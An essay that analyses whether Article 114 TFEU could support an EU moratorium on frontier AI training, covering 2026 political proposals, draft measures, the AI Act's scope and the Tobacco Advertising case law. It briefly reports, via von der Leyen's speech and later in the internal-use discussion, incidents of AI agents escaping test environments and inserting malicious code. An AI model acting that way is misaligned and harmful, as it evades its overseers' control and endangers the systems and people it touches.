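# Whether Article 114 TFEU could support an EU-wide moratorium on frontier AI training

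## The proposal to pause frontier AI training and the treaty power in question

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones to improve its internal market, the area in which goods, persons, services and capital move freely between member states. Much EU product law is based on it, as is most of the AI Act of 2024. The article might not support a moratorium (a ban or pause) on training the most capable AI models, because the EU has only the powers its treaties list, and these do not include a general power to protect the public from danger. The Court of Justice can annul a law that exceeds those powers, however serious the danger it addresses.

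### What EU politicians proposed in the autumn of 2026

The question became topical in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging rival laboratories to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, and seek an exemption from US competition law so that they could coordinate. He called on them to "pace the frontier". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time; the nearest category in the AI Act is the general-purpose model with systemic risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea the same day, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it on 15 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*).

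On 16 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen adopted the phrase in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She said the heads of the most advanced companies thought it "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning systems that improve themselves, and that if the developers were clear about this, Europe should be too. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she also pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code.

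In response, von der Leyen offered a meeting. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the official list of initiatives from the speech, has three entries on AI: a discussion with the main frontier laboratories on how Europe can support the industry's own efforts, further work with partner countries on evaluation and early warning, and a set of industrial projects in sectors such as health and transport. None of these is a law restricting training. The list does include legislation in other areas, such as the EU Kids Act, a child protection proposal due the next day that includes age limits for social media. Stanciuc noted that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories and named no company.

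Members of the Parliament went further, mostly by seeking an agreement with other powers. In early October the Committee on Constitutional Affairs backed a call for an international AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. In a plenary debate on 22 October the German member Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind the United States and China, and Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted an inspection regime like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems enter the market. The chamber was divided, and Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, recounted that the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari accused Greens and Socialists of demanding more regulation while European developers fell behind. Κωστάκη (2026), in *Κόστα*, reported for the Cyprus News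 Agency that António Costa, president of the European Council, the body of EU heads of state or government, had already called at the UN General Assembly in September for a global system of AI governance under the United Nations.

National leaders met in Dublin on 13 November to discuss AI and support for Ukraine, the two subjects on the agenda (European Council, *Informal meeting of heads of state or government*, 2026). Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate known for his warnings about AI, were there to brief them, but competitiveness came first on the programme, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. It also came first in the results. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) describes a call for more investment and a plan for seven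 "gigafactories", large data centres for developing AI models, for which von der Leyen expected to mobilise about 30 billion euros. On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and promised that the leaders would return to the subject in February 2027. The EU's declared policy is therefore to expand the capacity for training models on its territory, which is hard to reconcile with a pause on using that capacity.

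Even a firm call from Dublin would have had no legal force, because the EU treaties bar the European Council from legislating. Others have pressed for full use of existing law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the leaders to back full enforcement of the AI Act, including through fines and the removal of models from the market. The Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, and Brussels was renewing its push for a global pact after the US midterm elections. *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that in early December Costa named steering technological change as one of EU leaders' three main responsibilities.

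By then no EU institution had proposed a binding moratorium. Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had complained after the September speech that Brussels lacked a credible answer for when nobody can show that a system remains under meaningful human control. A moratorium would be one such answer. Testing whether the treaties allow it requires specifying what it would forbid.

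### Three model measures

A training run produces a model. Developers feed very large amounts of data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, while a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. The result is a file that its owner can copy, run inside the company or sell access to, and that others can steal.

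People who want a pause tend to target training because a rule about sale takes effect only after the model exists, and some of the harms that von der Leyen described do not depend on a sale. An agent can escape from a test environment before its developer has offered it to anybody, and a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The argument for restricting sale instead is that it would affect more developers. Most of the world's leading AI developers work outside Europe, a point that sceptics raised at once, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). A ban on training within the EU would leave their training runs in America or China untouched, whereas a ban on sale would at least deprive them of European customers.

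The legal analysis needs definite texts, so it uses three model measures, each reduced to a single operative sentence.

| Measure | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Market ban | "No provider shall place on the Union market a general-purpose AI model that exceeds the threshold in Annex I." |
| Training ban | "No person shall carry out in the Union a training run that exceeds the threshold in Annex I, whether or not that person intends to place the resulting model on the market." |
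| Conditional pause | "No person shall carry out in the Union a training run that exceeds the threshold in Annex I without authorisation from the competent Union body, which may suspend such runs for renewable periods of six months." |

"Placing on the market" means first making a product or model available in the EU, and it triggers most duties under the AI Act. The market ban has the same trigger, but the training ban applies to conduct that may never lead to a sale. The conditional pause allows training in principle, but an EU body decides when. The six months and the threshold are placeholders, because the choice of treaty article depends on what a law does and what it is for, and much less on where such limits are set. A drafter could express the threshold in computing power or in tested capability.

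### Conferral, legal basis and harmonisation

Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the TFEU's companion treaty, the EU has only the powers that its treaties give it, and all others stay with the member states. A national parliament can usually pass a law on any subject unless its constitution forbids it, but the EU legislature needs a treaty article that permits the law.

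The treaty article on which an EU law rests is its legal basis. It determines the purpose the law may serve and the procedure for adopting it, and drafters cite it in the preamble. The Court of Justice has held for decades that drafters must choose the legal basis using objective factors open to judicial review, above all the aim and content of the measure, and not convenience. Citing Article 114 in the preamble of a training ban would therefore not be enough if the ban's aim and content required a different legal basis.

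Article 114 permits harmonisation, which the treaty calls "approximation of laws". A common EU rule replaces rules that differ between member states. For example, a single limit on a chemical in toys can replace 27 national limits, so that a manufacturer can sell the same toy throughout the EU. Harmonisation may well raise the level of safety, but the power exists to improve the market, and in 2000 the Court annulled a directive against tobacco advertising because it did not serve that purpose. Much of the dispute over a moratorium is about whether a rule that stops an activity altogether can count as approximation.

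### The text of Article 114

Paragraph 1 of Article 114 empowers the Parliament and the Council, which consists of ministers from the national governments, to adopt measures that approximate national provisions and "have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". The paragraph begins "save where otherwise provided in the Treaties", so if another article deals specifically with the matter, that article applies instead. An opponent of a moratorium could therefore argue either that the measure has no real connection with the market or that, even if it has one, its centre of gravity lies in a field covered by another article.

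Article 114(2) excludes tax, the free movement of persons, and the rights and interests of employed persons from the power. The three model measures involve none of these. A heavy levy on large training runs, intended to slow AI development, would fall under the tax exclusion. It would need one of the treaty's tax powers or the older harmonisation power in Article 115, both of which require every government in the Council to agree.

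Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to start from a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers, and to pay particular attention to new developments "based on scientific facts". Supporters of a moratorium will rely on this paragraph, since it shows that a market law may also be a strict safety law. But it governs the content of proposals made under paragraph 1, so it cannot replace the market purpose that paragraph 1 requires.

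The remaining seven paragraphs deal with states that want to depart from the common rule. Under paragraph 4, a state may keep existing stricter rules on the grounds listed in Article 36 (including public security and the protection of human life and health) or to protect the environment or the working environment. Paragraph 5 covers new national rules and is much narrower. The state needs new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state which arose after the EU measure. In both cases the state must notify the Commission, which under paragraph 6 has six months to approve or reject the rules after checking for disguised restrictions on trade. If the Commission does not decide in time, the rules count as approved. It may take up to six months more in complex cases that pose no danger to human health. Paragraph 7 requires the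 Commission, after approving a departure, to examine whether the common rule itself should change, and paragraph 8 requires a similar review when a state raises a specific public-health problem. Paragraph 9 allows the Commission and other states to take a state that abuses these exceptions directly to the Court. Paragraph 10 requires EU measures, "in appropriate cases", to include a safeguard clause that lets states take provisional steps for the non-economic reasons in Article 36, subject to EU control.

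A weak harmonisation law could leave Europe with fewer ways to pause frontier AI training than no law at all. If the EU adopted a mild common rule on training that left states no room to go further, a government that later wanted a national moratorium could hardly use paragraph 5, because the danger from a frontier model is scarcely specific to one country and is hard to classify as an environmental or workplace matter. The government would have to depend on the safeguard clause, if the legislature had included one, and that clause covers only provisional measures.

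### Who can block the law and who can challenge it

A law under Article 114 starts with a proposal from the Commission. The Parliament and the Council can each request one but cannot compel it, so even if the calls from Strasbourg in October had concerned an EU law, they would have needed the Commission's agreement. After the EU's Economic and Social Committee gives its opinion, the Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text. At first reading, the Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast. To amend or reject the Council's version at second reading, it needs a majority of all its members. The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states (currently 15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

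Thirteen governments can therefore block such a law. A smaller group of at least four can also block it if their countries hold more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have well over that share but would still need a fourth country.

France, home of Mistral, could plausibly oppose the training ban, since President Emmanuel Macron called in Dublin for greater investment and for European AI companies to have access to computing power. France would need at least three allies to block the ban under Article 114, but its own vote would be enough under a treaty article that requires unanimity, such as Article 352, the flexibility clause for cases where no other article gives the EU the necessary power.

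Governments have long understood that the choice of legal basis matters. In the 1980s the Commission proposed a directive on waste from the titanium dioxide industry under the predecessor of Article 114, which required a qualified majority in the Council. The Council adopted the directive in 1989 but based it on the environmental article of the time, which required unanimity and gave the Parliament a weaker role. The Commission sued, and in 1991 the Court annulled the directive because it rested on the wrong article, without anyone having to show that the waste rules themselves were bad. A moratorium adopted on the wrong basis would be annulled for the same reason, whatever the evidence about AI risk.

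One of the two main routes to the Court is a direct action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU. A member state can bring this action within about two months of the law's publication, and can argue, among other grounds, that the EU lacked the power to adopt the law. The state need not show that the law harms it, and it can sue even if it voted in favour. For a government outvoted under Article 114, this is the closest remaining option to a veto. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council have the same right to sue.

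It is harder for an AI company to challenge a law directly, because it must show that the law concerns it individually, which the Court rarely accepts for rules written in general terms. Instead, the company usually contests a fine or an order based on the law in a national court and argues there that the law itself is invalid. A national judge cannot strike down EU legislation, so one who finds the argument convincing must refer the question to the Court of Justice under Article 267.

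The conditional pause would open a shorter path to court, because a decision to suspend a particular training run would be addressed to a specific company. That company could challenge the decision directly before the EU's General Court and argue in the same case that the underlying law lacked a proper legal basis. But a challenge does not by itself suspend an EU measure, and a judgment commonly takes more than a year. Unless the court granted interim relief, a six-month suspension could run out before the company won.

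## What the AI Act's legal basis already covers

The EU has already adopted rules under Article 114 that ban some AI systems and let it require a company to withdraw a model from the market. Neither rule clearly covers the training of a model that its developer keeps to itself. The AI Act does not regulate most research and development, and the reasons stated in the law concern policy rather than the limits of the treaty.

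### The reasons for using Article 114

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs of reasons that the Court consults to determine a law's aim. Recital 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market through a uniform framework for developing, selling and using AI systems. Recital 3 adds that some member states had "already explored" national rules to make AI trustworthy and safe, and that diverging rules could fragment the market and leave companies unsure of the law. The Act therefore imposes the same duties in every member state. In exchange, AI-based goods and services may cross borders freely, and recital 1 bars member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it.

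Recital 3 of the AI Act offers little evidence of fragmentation. It names no country, cites no national law already in force, and concerns AI systems rather than general-purpose models. Drafters of a moratorium could also cite fragmentation, but they would need facts about national rules on frontier models.

The Act also rests on Article 16 TFEU, which empowers the EU to legislate on personal data protection. Recital 3 confines this second legal basis to the rules on three police uses of AI: remotely identifying people by biometric data such as their faces, assessing the risk that individuals pose, and sorting people into categories by their biometric data. These rules limit what the police may do with information about people, whoever supplied the software, so Article 114, which concerns the internal market, could not easily support them alone.

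### The Council's lawyers on the main objective

During negotiations on the Commission's 2021 proposal, national officials asked the Council's lawyers to put their advice on the legal basis in writing. The Council of the European Union's *Opinion of the Legal Service* (2022) deals with the use of AI by police and courts, and in particular with whether Article 87(2), on police cooperation, should replace Article 114. The lawyers applied the Court's usual method, under which a law with two purposes needs the legal basis that fits the main one. It may have two bases only if the purposes are inextricably linked, neither is secondary to the other, and the two procedures are compatible.

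The lawyers concluded that the proposed AI Act's main objective was to improve the functioning of the internal market. The proposal set up a "product safety framework" with four categories of risk, and high-risk systems needed the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, before sale. None of its stated aims concerned public security. The high-risk rules did not decide whether the police should use AI. They affected policing only indirectly, if at all, and the lawyers considered such effects irrelevant to the choice of legal basis. The lawyers also relied on a 2019 firearms judgment, in which the Court accepted that differing safety rules for goods obstruct trade, even where the law at issue was a response to terrorism.

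The lawyers treated live facial recognition by police in public places separately. The Commission said that few if any member states had laws permitting it, and nobody had produced hard evidence that existing practice would have to change. The lawyers nevertheless found the aim of protecting personal data inextricably linked to the market aim, so they approved adding Article 16 as a legal basis. They also said the provision was a prohibition only in form, because it set strict conditions for exceptional use.

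This reasoning supports a market ban more than a training ban. The lawyers described the core of the proposal as rules on what a provider must do to put software on the market safely, and a training ban sets no such requirements. Their advice does not bind the Court, and it came before the legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the 2023 negotiations. No opinion on that chapter has comparable standing in the debate.

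### What triggers the Act, and what it excludes

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. People use the system, which typically combines a model with an interface, tools and permission to act on other software.

The Act applies to an AI system when its provider places it on the market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. It also applies when the provider puts the system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", or when a deployer located in the EU uses it. Companies abroad are covered too if people in the EU use the output of their systems. According to the European Commission's published questions and answers, the rules for general-purpose models apply to providers who place such models on the EU market, wherever those providers are established. Putting a model into service does not by itself trigger those rules.

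Two exclusions protect research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Such activity must still comply with other EU law, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

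Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains the exclusion by saying that the Act should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. It does not suggest that the treaty required the exclusion. An opponent of a training ban can cite Article 2(8) as evidence of what the legislature thought wise in 2024, but the treaty and the case law determine whether Article 114 can cover research at all.

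### Duties that reach back into training

The chapter on general-purpose models fits awkwardly with Article 2(8) because several of its duties concern the training run itself. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that chips perform. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives that figure and a lower one, 10²³, above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. Under Article 52 of the Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold or of learning that it will meet it. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the duty to notify can arise before training ends, and perhaps before it begins.

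Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks, including risks that arise from development. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission takes the view that these duties start with the pre-training run, the first and largest stage of training, and continue through every later phase. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and it contains a stronger commitment. Signatories will "only proceed with the development" and use of a model if they find its systemic risks acceptable, according to the measure quoted in Pistillo (2025), *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

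The definition of a provider can reconcile these duties with Article 2(8). For this purpose, a provider is somebody who develops a model and places it on the market, so the Act regulates training as a stage in bringing a product to market. During training, however, nobody can be certain that the model will be released. If the duties arose only on release, the two-week deadline would have no purpose for a developer still training a model, so the better reading is that an intention to release is enough. A developer who sincerely has no such intention falls outside these duties.

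The Code's commitment is the closest this system comes to the conditional pause, but the developer itself judges whether the risk is acceptable and whether to continue. No EU body authorises the training run, and a developer may decline to sign the Code and show compliance in another way.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.

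The Commission may demand documents and information from a model's provider under Article 91. If these do not show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may do this through the provider's interfaces or with access to the source code, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

The strongest powers are in Article 93 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*, consolidated text on the Commission's website). "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation, to mitigate risks if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, or to restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider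 then offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The November civil-society letter that called for removing models from the market was in effect calling for the Commission to use its Article 93 power. The result would resemble that of the market ban, but the Commission has to justify using the power model by model. Whether that makes it a milder alternative is a question for the proportionality test.

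The AI Act does not list the permitted "mitigation measures", so the Commission could at least arguably use one to suspend further training of a model already on the market. But this power depends on an evaluation of a particular model, and using concern about one model to halt work on its successor would be a stretch. A general suspension of large training runs would need new legislation.

### A laboratory that trains a model and never releases it

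Suppose a company rents a data centre in Finland and trains a model with five times the threshold amount of computation. It keeps the weights on its own servers and does not sell access. Its engineers use the model to write software and help design its successor.

The Act barely regulates the company during training. Article 2(8) excludes the activity, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. If the company does not intend to release the model, it is not a provider, so it need not notify the Commission, and the Commission cannot use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 against it. Other EU law still applies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a national data protection authority can prohibit the processing of personal data, which could halt a training run that uses such data unlawfully.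 That power does not depend on the model's capabilities, and the company could resume training without the unlawfully used data.

Internal use is harder to classify. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the argument for covering it. A model becomes useful to engineers once the company builds it into a system with tools and permissions. The company puts that system into service when it supplies it for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, so the duties on models apply as well. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would cover weaker internal systems but not those built on the most capable models.

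The argument has a gap because the same recital excludes a company's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If the company sells nothing that depends on the model, the exclusion applies. If it uses the model to build a successor that it plans to sell, the process is much less clearly "purely internal", and the Commission could reasonably argue that the model duties apply. Many such disputes would depend on the meaning of "essential", which the Act does not define.

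The company might also invoke the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). Pistillo reads it narrowly, drawing on the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which separates scientific research from research aimed at products. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year, and its guidance describes work at laboratory scale. By analogy, small models that researchers train to study dangerous behaviour would qualify, while a large run intended to increase capability would not. The analogy is helpful but not decisive because, as Pistillo acknowledges, the General Data Protection Regulation uses the term "scientific research" broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

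| What the company does in the EU | Duties on the model | Powers that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests the model, with no plan to release it | None, under Article 2(8) | None in the AI Act; data protection authorities can act on personal data |
| Uses it solely for scientific research | None, under Article 2(6) | None in the AI Act |
| Lets staff use it for work on which no product or service depends | None, under recital 97, unless it affects people's rights | The AI Office's powers over AI systems, if the internal system counts as put into service |
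| Uses it to build or run something that it sells | Arguably the full duties for systemic-risk models | Articles 91 to 93, and the AI Office's powers over AI systems |

In the last case, an order to withdraw the model would presumably end its internal use, but it would not prohibit the next training run. An agent escaping from a test environment during development, one of the harms von der Leyen described in September, would usually fall in the first row, where the Act provides no power to intervene.

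The powers over AI systems in the table come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the legislature adopted on 8 July 2026. It gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, seal rooms during an inspection and order access to a system. It can also impose daily penalties to enforce its decisions, whereas Article 101 provides only for fines against providers of models. But these powers serve to enforce duties found elsewhere in the Act, and few of those duties apply to an internal coding assistant, which is not normally a high-risk system. Inspectors could therefore enter the Finnish laboratory and find little that they were entitled to stop. The amending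 regulation did not change Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

### The bans in Article 5

The Act's eight original prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. They cover AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, systems that score people on their social behaviour and so expose them to unjustified treatment, and systems that infer emotions at work or in school, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Most forbid placing the system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but none forbids training a model. Companies that breach them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

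The amending regulation added two more prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent ("nudification" apps), and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches either prohibition if the system is intended for that purpose, or if its design, training or capabilities make such output a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaches them only by using a system to generate such material.

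These bans are the newest examples of prohibition under Article 114, and the preamble cites no other specific treaty article. Their scope matters as much for a moratorium as their legal basis. According to recital 12, the prohibition should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" of AI systems to generate images. The legislature thus considered how a system's training contributes to harm and still attached liability to its sale, entry into service or use. A provider can also avoid the second form of the ban by installing safeguards. The market ban would not offer that option, because it depends only on whether a model exceeds a threshold.

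The recitals on the new bans describe sexual violence, harm to children and the need to give providers and deployers clarity, but they identify no two national laws that differed on nudification apps. The European Union relied instead on the objectives of the original Act, which the amendment was meant to pursue. A supporter of a moratorium could cite this to show that Parliament and the Council are willing to add a ban under Article 114 when they consider a harm grave enough. However, the Court has long held that the institutions' practice cannot change the treaty's rules, and it has not yet decided whether Article 114 supports these prohibitions.

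### A market law or a fundamental-rights law

Scholars disagree about what sort of law the AI Act is. On one view, it is market-integration law whose greatest effect may be to displace national rules. Claire Boine and David Rolnick, whom Pistillo cites, describe it as "rooted in classic EU product safety law". In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the proposal could broadly pre-empt national law. It covered AI systems in general but imposed demanding duties on only a few, so it might prevent member states from regulating the rest.

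Others think the Act's main purpose is to protect rights, and that market regulation is the means of doing so. Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act* connects the law with a commitment to protecting core EU values, but describes it as only "purporting" to create a comprehensive regime. Much in the Act's text supports this view. Recital 1 mentions democracy and the rule of law, certain deployers must assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and authorities that protect those rights can obtain documentation about AI systems.

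The disagreement matters legally because the EU has no general power to legislate for fundamental rights, and its Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly creates none. A persuasive argument that the Act is really about rights therefore weakens its basis in Article 114, unless the rules also serve the market. The Council's lawyers avoided this difficulty by treating common protection of health, safety and rights as part of a level playing field. That reasoning works well for conditions of sale but less well for a ban, because a product that nobody may sell does not need common conditions of sale.

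Supporters of a moratorium therefore have reason to prefer the market reading, even though it comes with pre-emption. It is unclear whether that pre-emption extends to training. Recital 1 bars member states from restricting the "development" of AI systems, but Article 2(8) puts development before release outside the Act, and the Court does not allow a recital to override an article. Recital 9 also preserves some national laws with other legitimate aims, such as labour law and the protection of minors, where they are not specific to AI. A member state could probably prohibit very large training runs on its territory today without breaching the AI Act, although it would have to respect the treaty's rules on free movement. If several states did so on different terms, they would give the Commission evidence that recital 3 lacks, namely conflicting national laws in force on the training of frontier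 models.

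## The requirement of a genuine internal-market purpose

Conflicting national laws would strengthen the Commission's case, but they would not be enough by themselves. In a challenge to a law based on Article 114, the Court of Justice checks whether the law genuinely improves the internal market. In the leading decision, *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), case C-376/98, usually called Tobacco Advertising I, the Court annulled a near-total advertising ban whose most obvious motive was public health. Anyone challenging a moratorium would probably start with that case.

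### The tobacco directive and Germany's objections

In July 1998 the Parliament and the Council adopted a directive that banned all tobacco advertising and sponsorship in the EU. It did not cover television because an earlier directive already prohibited tobacco advertising there. The only other exceptions were communications within the tobacco trade, advertising at points of sale, and publications from outside the EU that were not mainly intended for its market. The directive also banned promotional giveaways of tobacco and restricted the use of cigarette brands on other goods. Member states could adopt stricter rules to protect health.

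The legislature relied on Article 100a, the predecessor of Article 114, and on two articles about services. It could not use the treaty's article on public health, which excluded harmonisation of national laws designed to protect health. That exclusion is now in Article 168(5) TFEU.

Germany sued in October 1998, and tobacco manufacturers brought a parallel case that reached the Court through the High Court in London, according to the press release *The Court Annuls the Directive on the Advertising and Sponsorship of Tobacco* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2000). Germany argued that tobacco advertising was a national business, because companies adapted their campaigns to each country and hardly anyone traded posters or cinema advertisements across borders. Among the media that did cross borders, it said, only the press mattered economically, and even that trade was small. Well under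 5% of magazines went to other member states, and tobacco advertisements brought in 0.04% of German daily newspapers' advertising revenue in 1997. Germany added that countries that banned tobacco advertisements in their own press still let in foreign titles that carried them. Belgian and Irish law expressly allowed this, and attempts in the French courts to stop such imports had failed.

Germany also argued that the directive closed a market instead of opening one. The directive allowed only point-of-sale advertising, which accounted for 2% of the industry's advertising spending. In Germany's view, the directive's centre of gravity was public health, and the treaty ruled out harmonisation for that purpose.

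The Parliament and the Council, backed by the Commission, France, Finland and the United Kingdom, replied that Article 100a empowered them to regulate the market as well as to liberalise it. Earlier directives based on it had banned certain kinds of oral tobacco and the use of some dangerous substances. Finland, which had prohibited direct tobacco advertising since 1976, cited studies showing that sports programmes on its three national channels carried four hours of such advertising in one month of 1996. The Commission argued that health was the main or only aim of the national laws but became a secondary aim once the EU set out to align them. Defenders of a moratorium could make the same argument about national AI laws adopted purely for safety.

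### What the Court required of the legislature

The Court held that Article 100a did not confer a general power to regulate the internal market, because such a power would contradict the article's wording and the principle of conferral. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for the market's establishment and functioning. A "mere finding of disparities" between national rules, coupled with an abstract risk of obstacles or distortions, does not establish that aim. The Court reasoned that it would otherwise have nothing left to review when deciding whether a measure had the proper legal basis.

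The legislature may act before national laws have diverged enough to hinder trade between member states. But such obstacles to free movement must be likely to arise, and the measure must be designed to prevent them.

Distortions of competition must be appreciable, meaning that differing national rules must give some companies an advantage large and direct enough to justify EU legislation. National laws differ on most activities, and nearly every difference affects somebody's costs, so without this threshold the EU's powers would be "practically unlimited". Germany had asked for a similar threshold for obstacles to trade, but the Court did not adopt one in those terms.

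Once a measure meets these conditions, public health may be a decisive factor in the legislature's choices. The judges noted that the treaty required a high level of health protection in harmonisation and made health part of the EU's other policies. The exclusion in the health article only prevents the legislature from using another article to get around that exclusion.

### Why posters and ashtrays failed

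The Court then examined the different kinds of advertising. Newspapers carry advertisements across borders, and a state that bans those advertisements at home may one day refuse to let foreign papers in. The Court accepted Germany's evidence that no state was doing so, but found that obstacles were probable because national laws were becoming stricter. The EU could therefore have banned tobacco advertising in the press to keep newspapers circulating freely between member states.

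Banning tobacco advertisements on posters, café parasols and hotel ashtrays and in cinemas did nothing for trade, because nobody needed a common rule to move them between countries. The Court allows some extra rules that stop companies from evading a legitimate ban, but it said these bans clearly did not qualify.

The directive was also weak because it contained no clause guaranteeing free movement to products that complied with it, and it let member states impose stricter rules. Even a publisher that removed every tobacco advertisement had no guarantee under the directive of access to all national markets.

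The competition argument also failed for most of the ban. Advertising agencies in permissive countries earned more and enjoyed economies of scale, but the Court called the effects on competition remote and indirect, unlike those of differences in production costs. The argument was stronger for sponsorship. Where one country prohibited it and another did not, sports events moved, with considerable consequences for the businesses around them. This could have justified banning certain forms of sponsorship, but not all advertising. Strict national laws also left tobacco companies to compete mainly on price. The Court saw this as a restriction on ways of competing that applied equally to every company in the country, and noted that the directive would extend it to the whole EU.

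The EU could thus have lawfully adopted a partial ban, but the Court annulled the entire directive, without ruling on Germany's arguments about proportionality or fundamental rights. Saving the lawful parts would have meant rewriting a general prohibition, which the Court regarded as the legislature's job. Anyone drafting a moratorium should therefore put a market ban and a training ban in separate articles, or preferably in separate laws, so that the Court could annul one and leave the other in force.

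### The test as four premises

The judgment can be restated as an argument with four premises:

1. National rules on the activity differ, or probably will.
2. The difference obstructs trade between member states or appreciably distorts competition.
3. The EU measure actually removes or prevents that effect.
4. If all this is so, a safety motive does not invalidate the measure, even if it was decisive.

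Under Article 114, the danger of frontier AI training becomes relevant only after supporters of a moratorium have shown a problem in the internal market and a measure that solves it. The EU could not use this article to address a risk that every government handled in the same way, however large the risk was.

The test does not exclude AI. *Advertising (Tobacco Products)*, an entry in Max-EuP, an encyclopedia of European private law, describes the power as functional, meaning that the treaty defines it by what a measure does for the market and exempts no sector in advance unless another article provides otherwise. Public health has such an article, which is why the tobacco cases were so hard fought. A moratorium presented as a public-health law would face the same exclusion, but one presented as a general safety law would not.

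### How later rulings applied the test

The legislature tried again in 2003 with a narrower directive. It banned tobacco advertising in the press, on the internet and on radio, along with sponsorship of radio programmes and of events with a cross-border element. It no longer covered posters and cinemas, and a new clause guaranteed free movement to products that complied. Germany challenged the bans on press, internet and radio advertising. Advocate General Léger (2006) wrote in *Federal Republic of Germany v European Parliament and Council* that Germany wanted the Court to clarify what the first judgment meant for the choice of legal basis. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives a reasoned, non-binding opinion before the judges rule.

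The judges followed his proposal in December 2006 and dismissed all five of Germany's arguments. *Case C-380/03, Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament and Council* (2007), a note in a law journal, called the judgment a leading case on the division of powers between the EU and its members. The Court found that the contested provisions aimed to improve the internal market. Germany had objected that many newspapers were sold only locally, but the Court did not require a link to cross-border trade in every situation that a harmonising law covered. A ban limited to newspapers that crossed borders would have had uncertain boundaries. By the same logic, a law on large training runs would not fail merely because some of them served only domestic customers.

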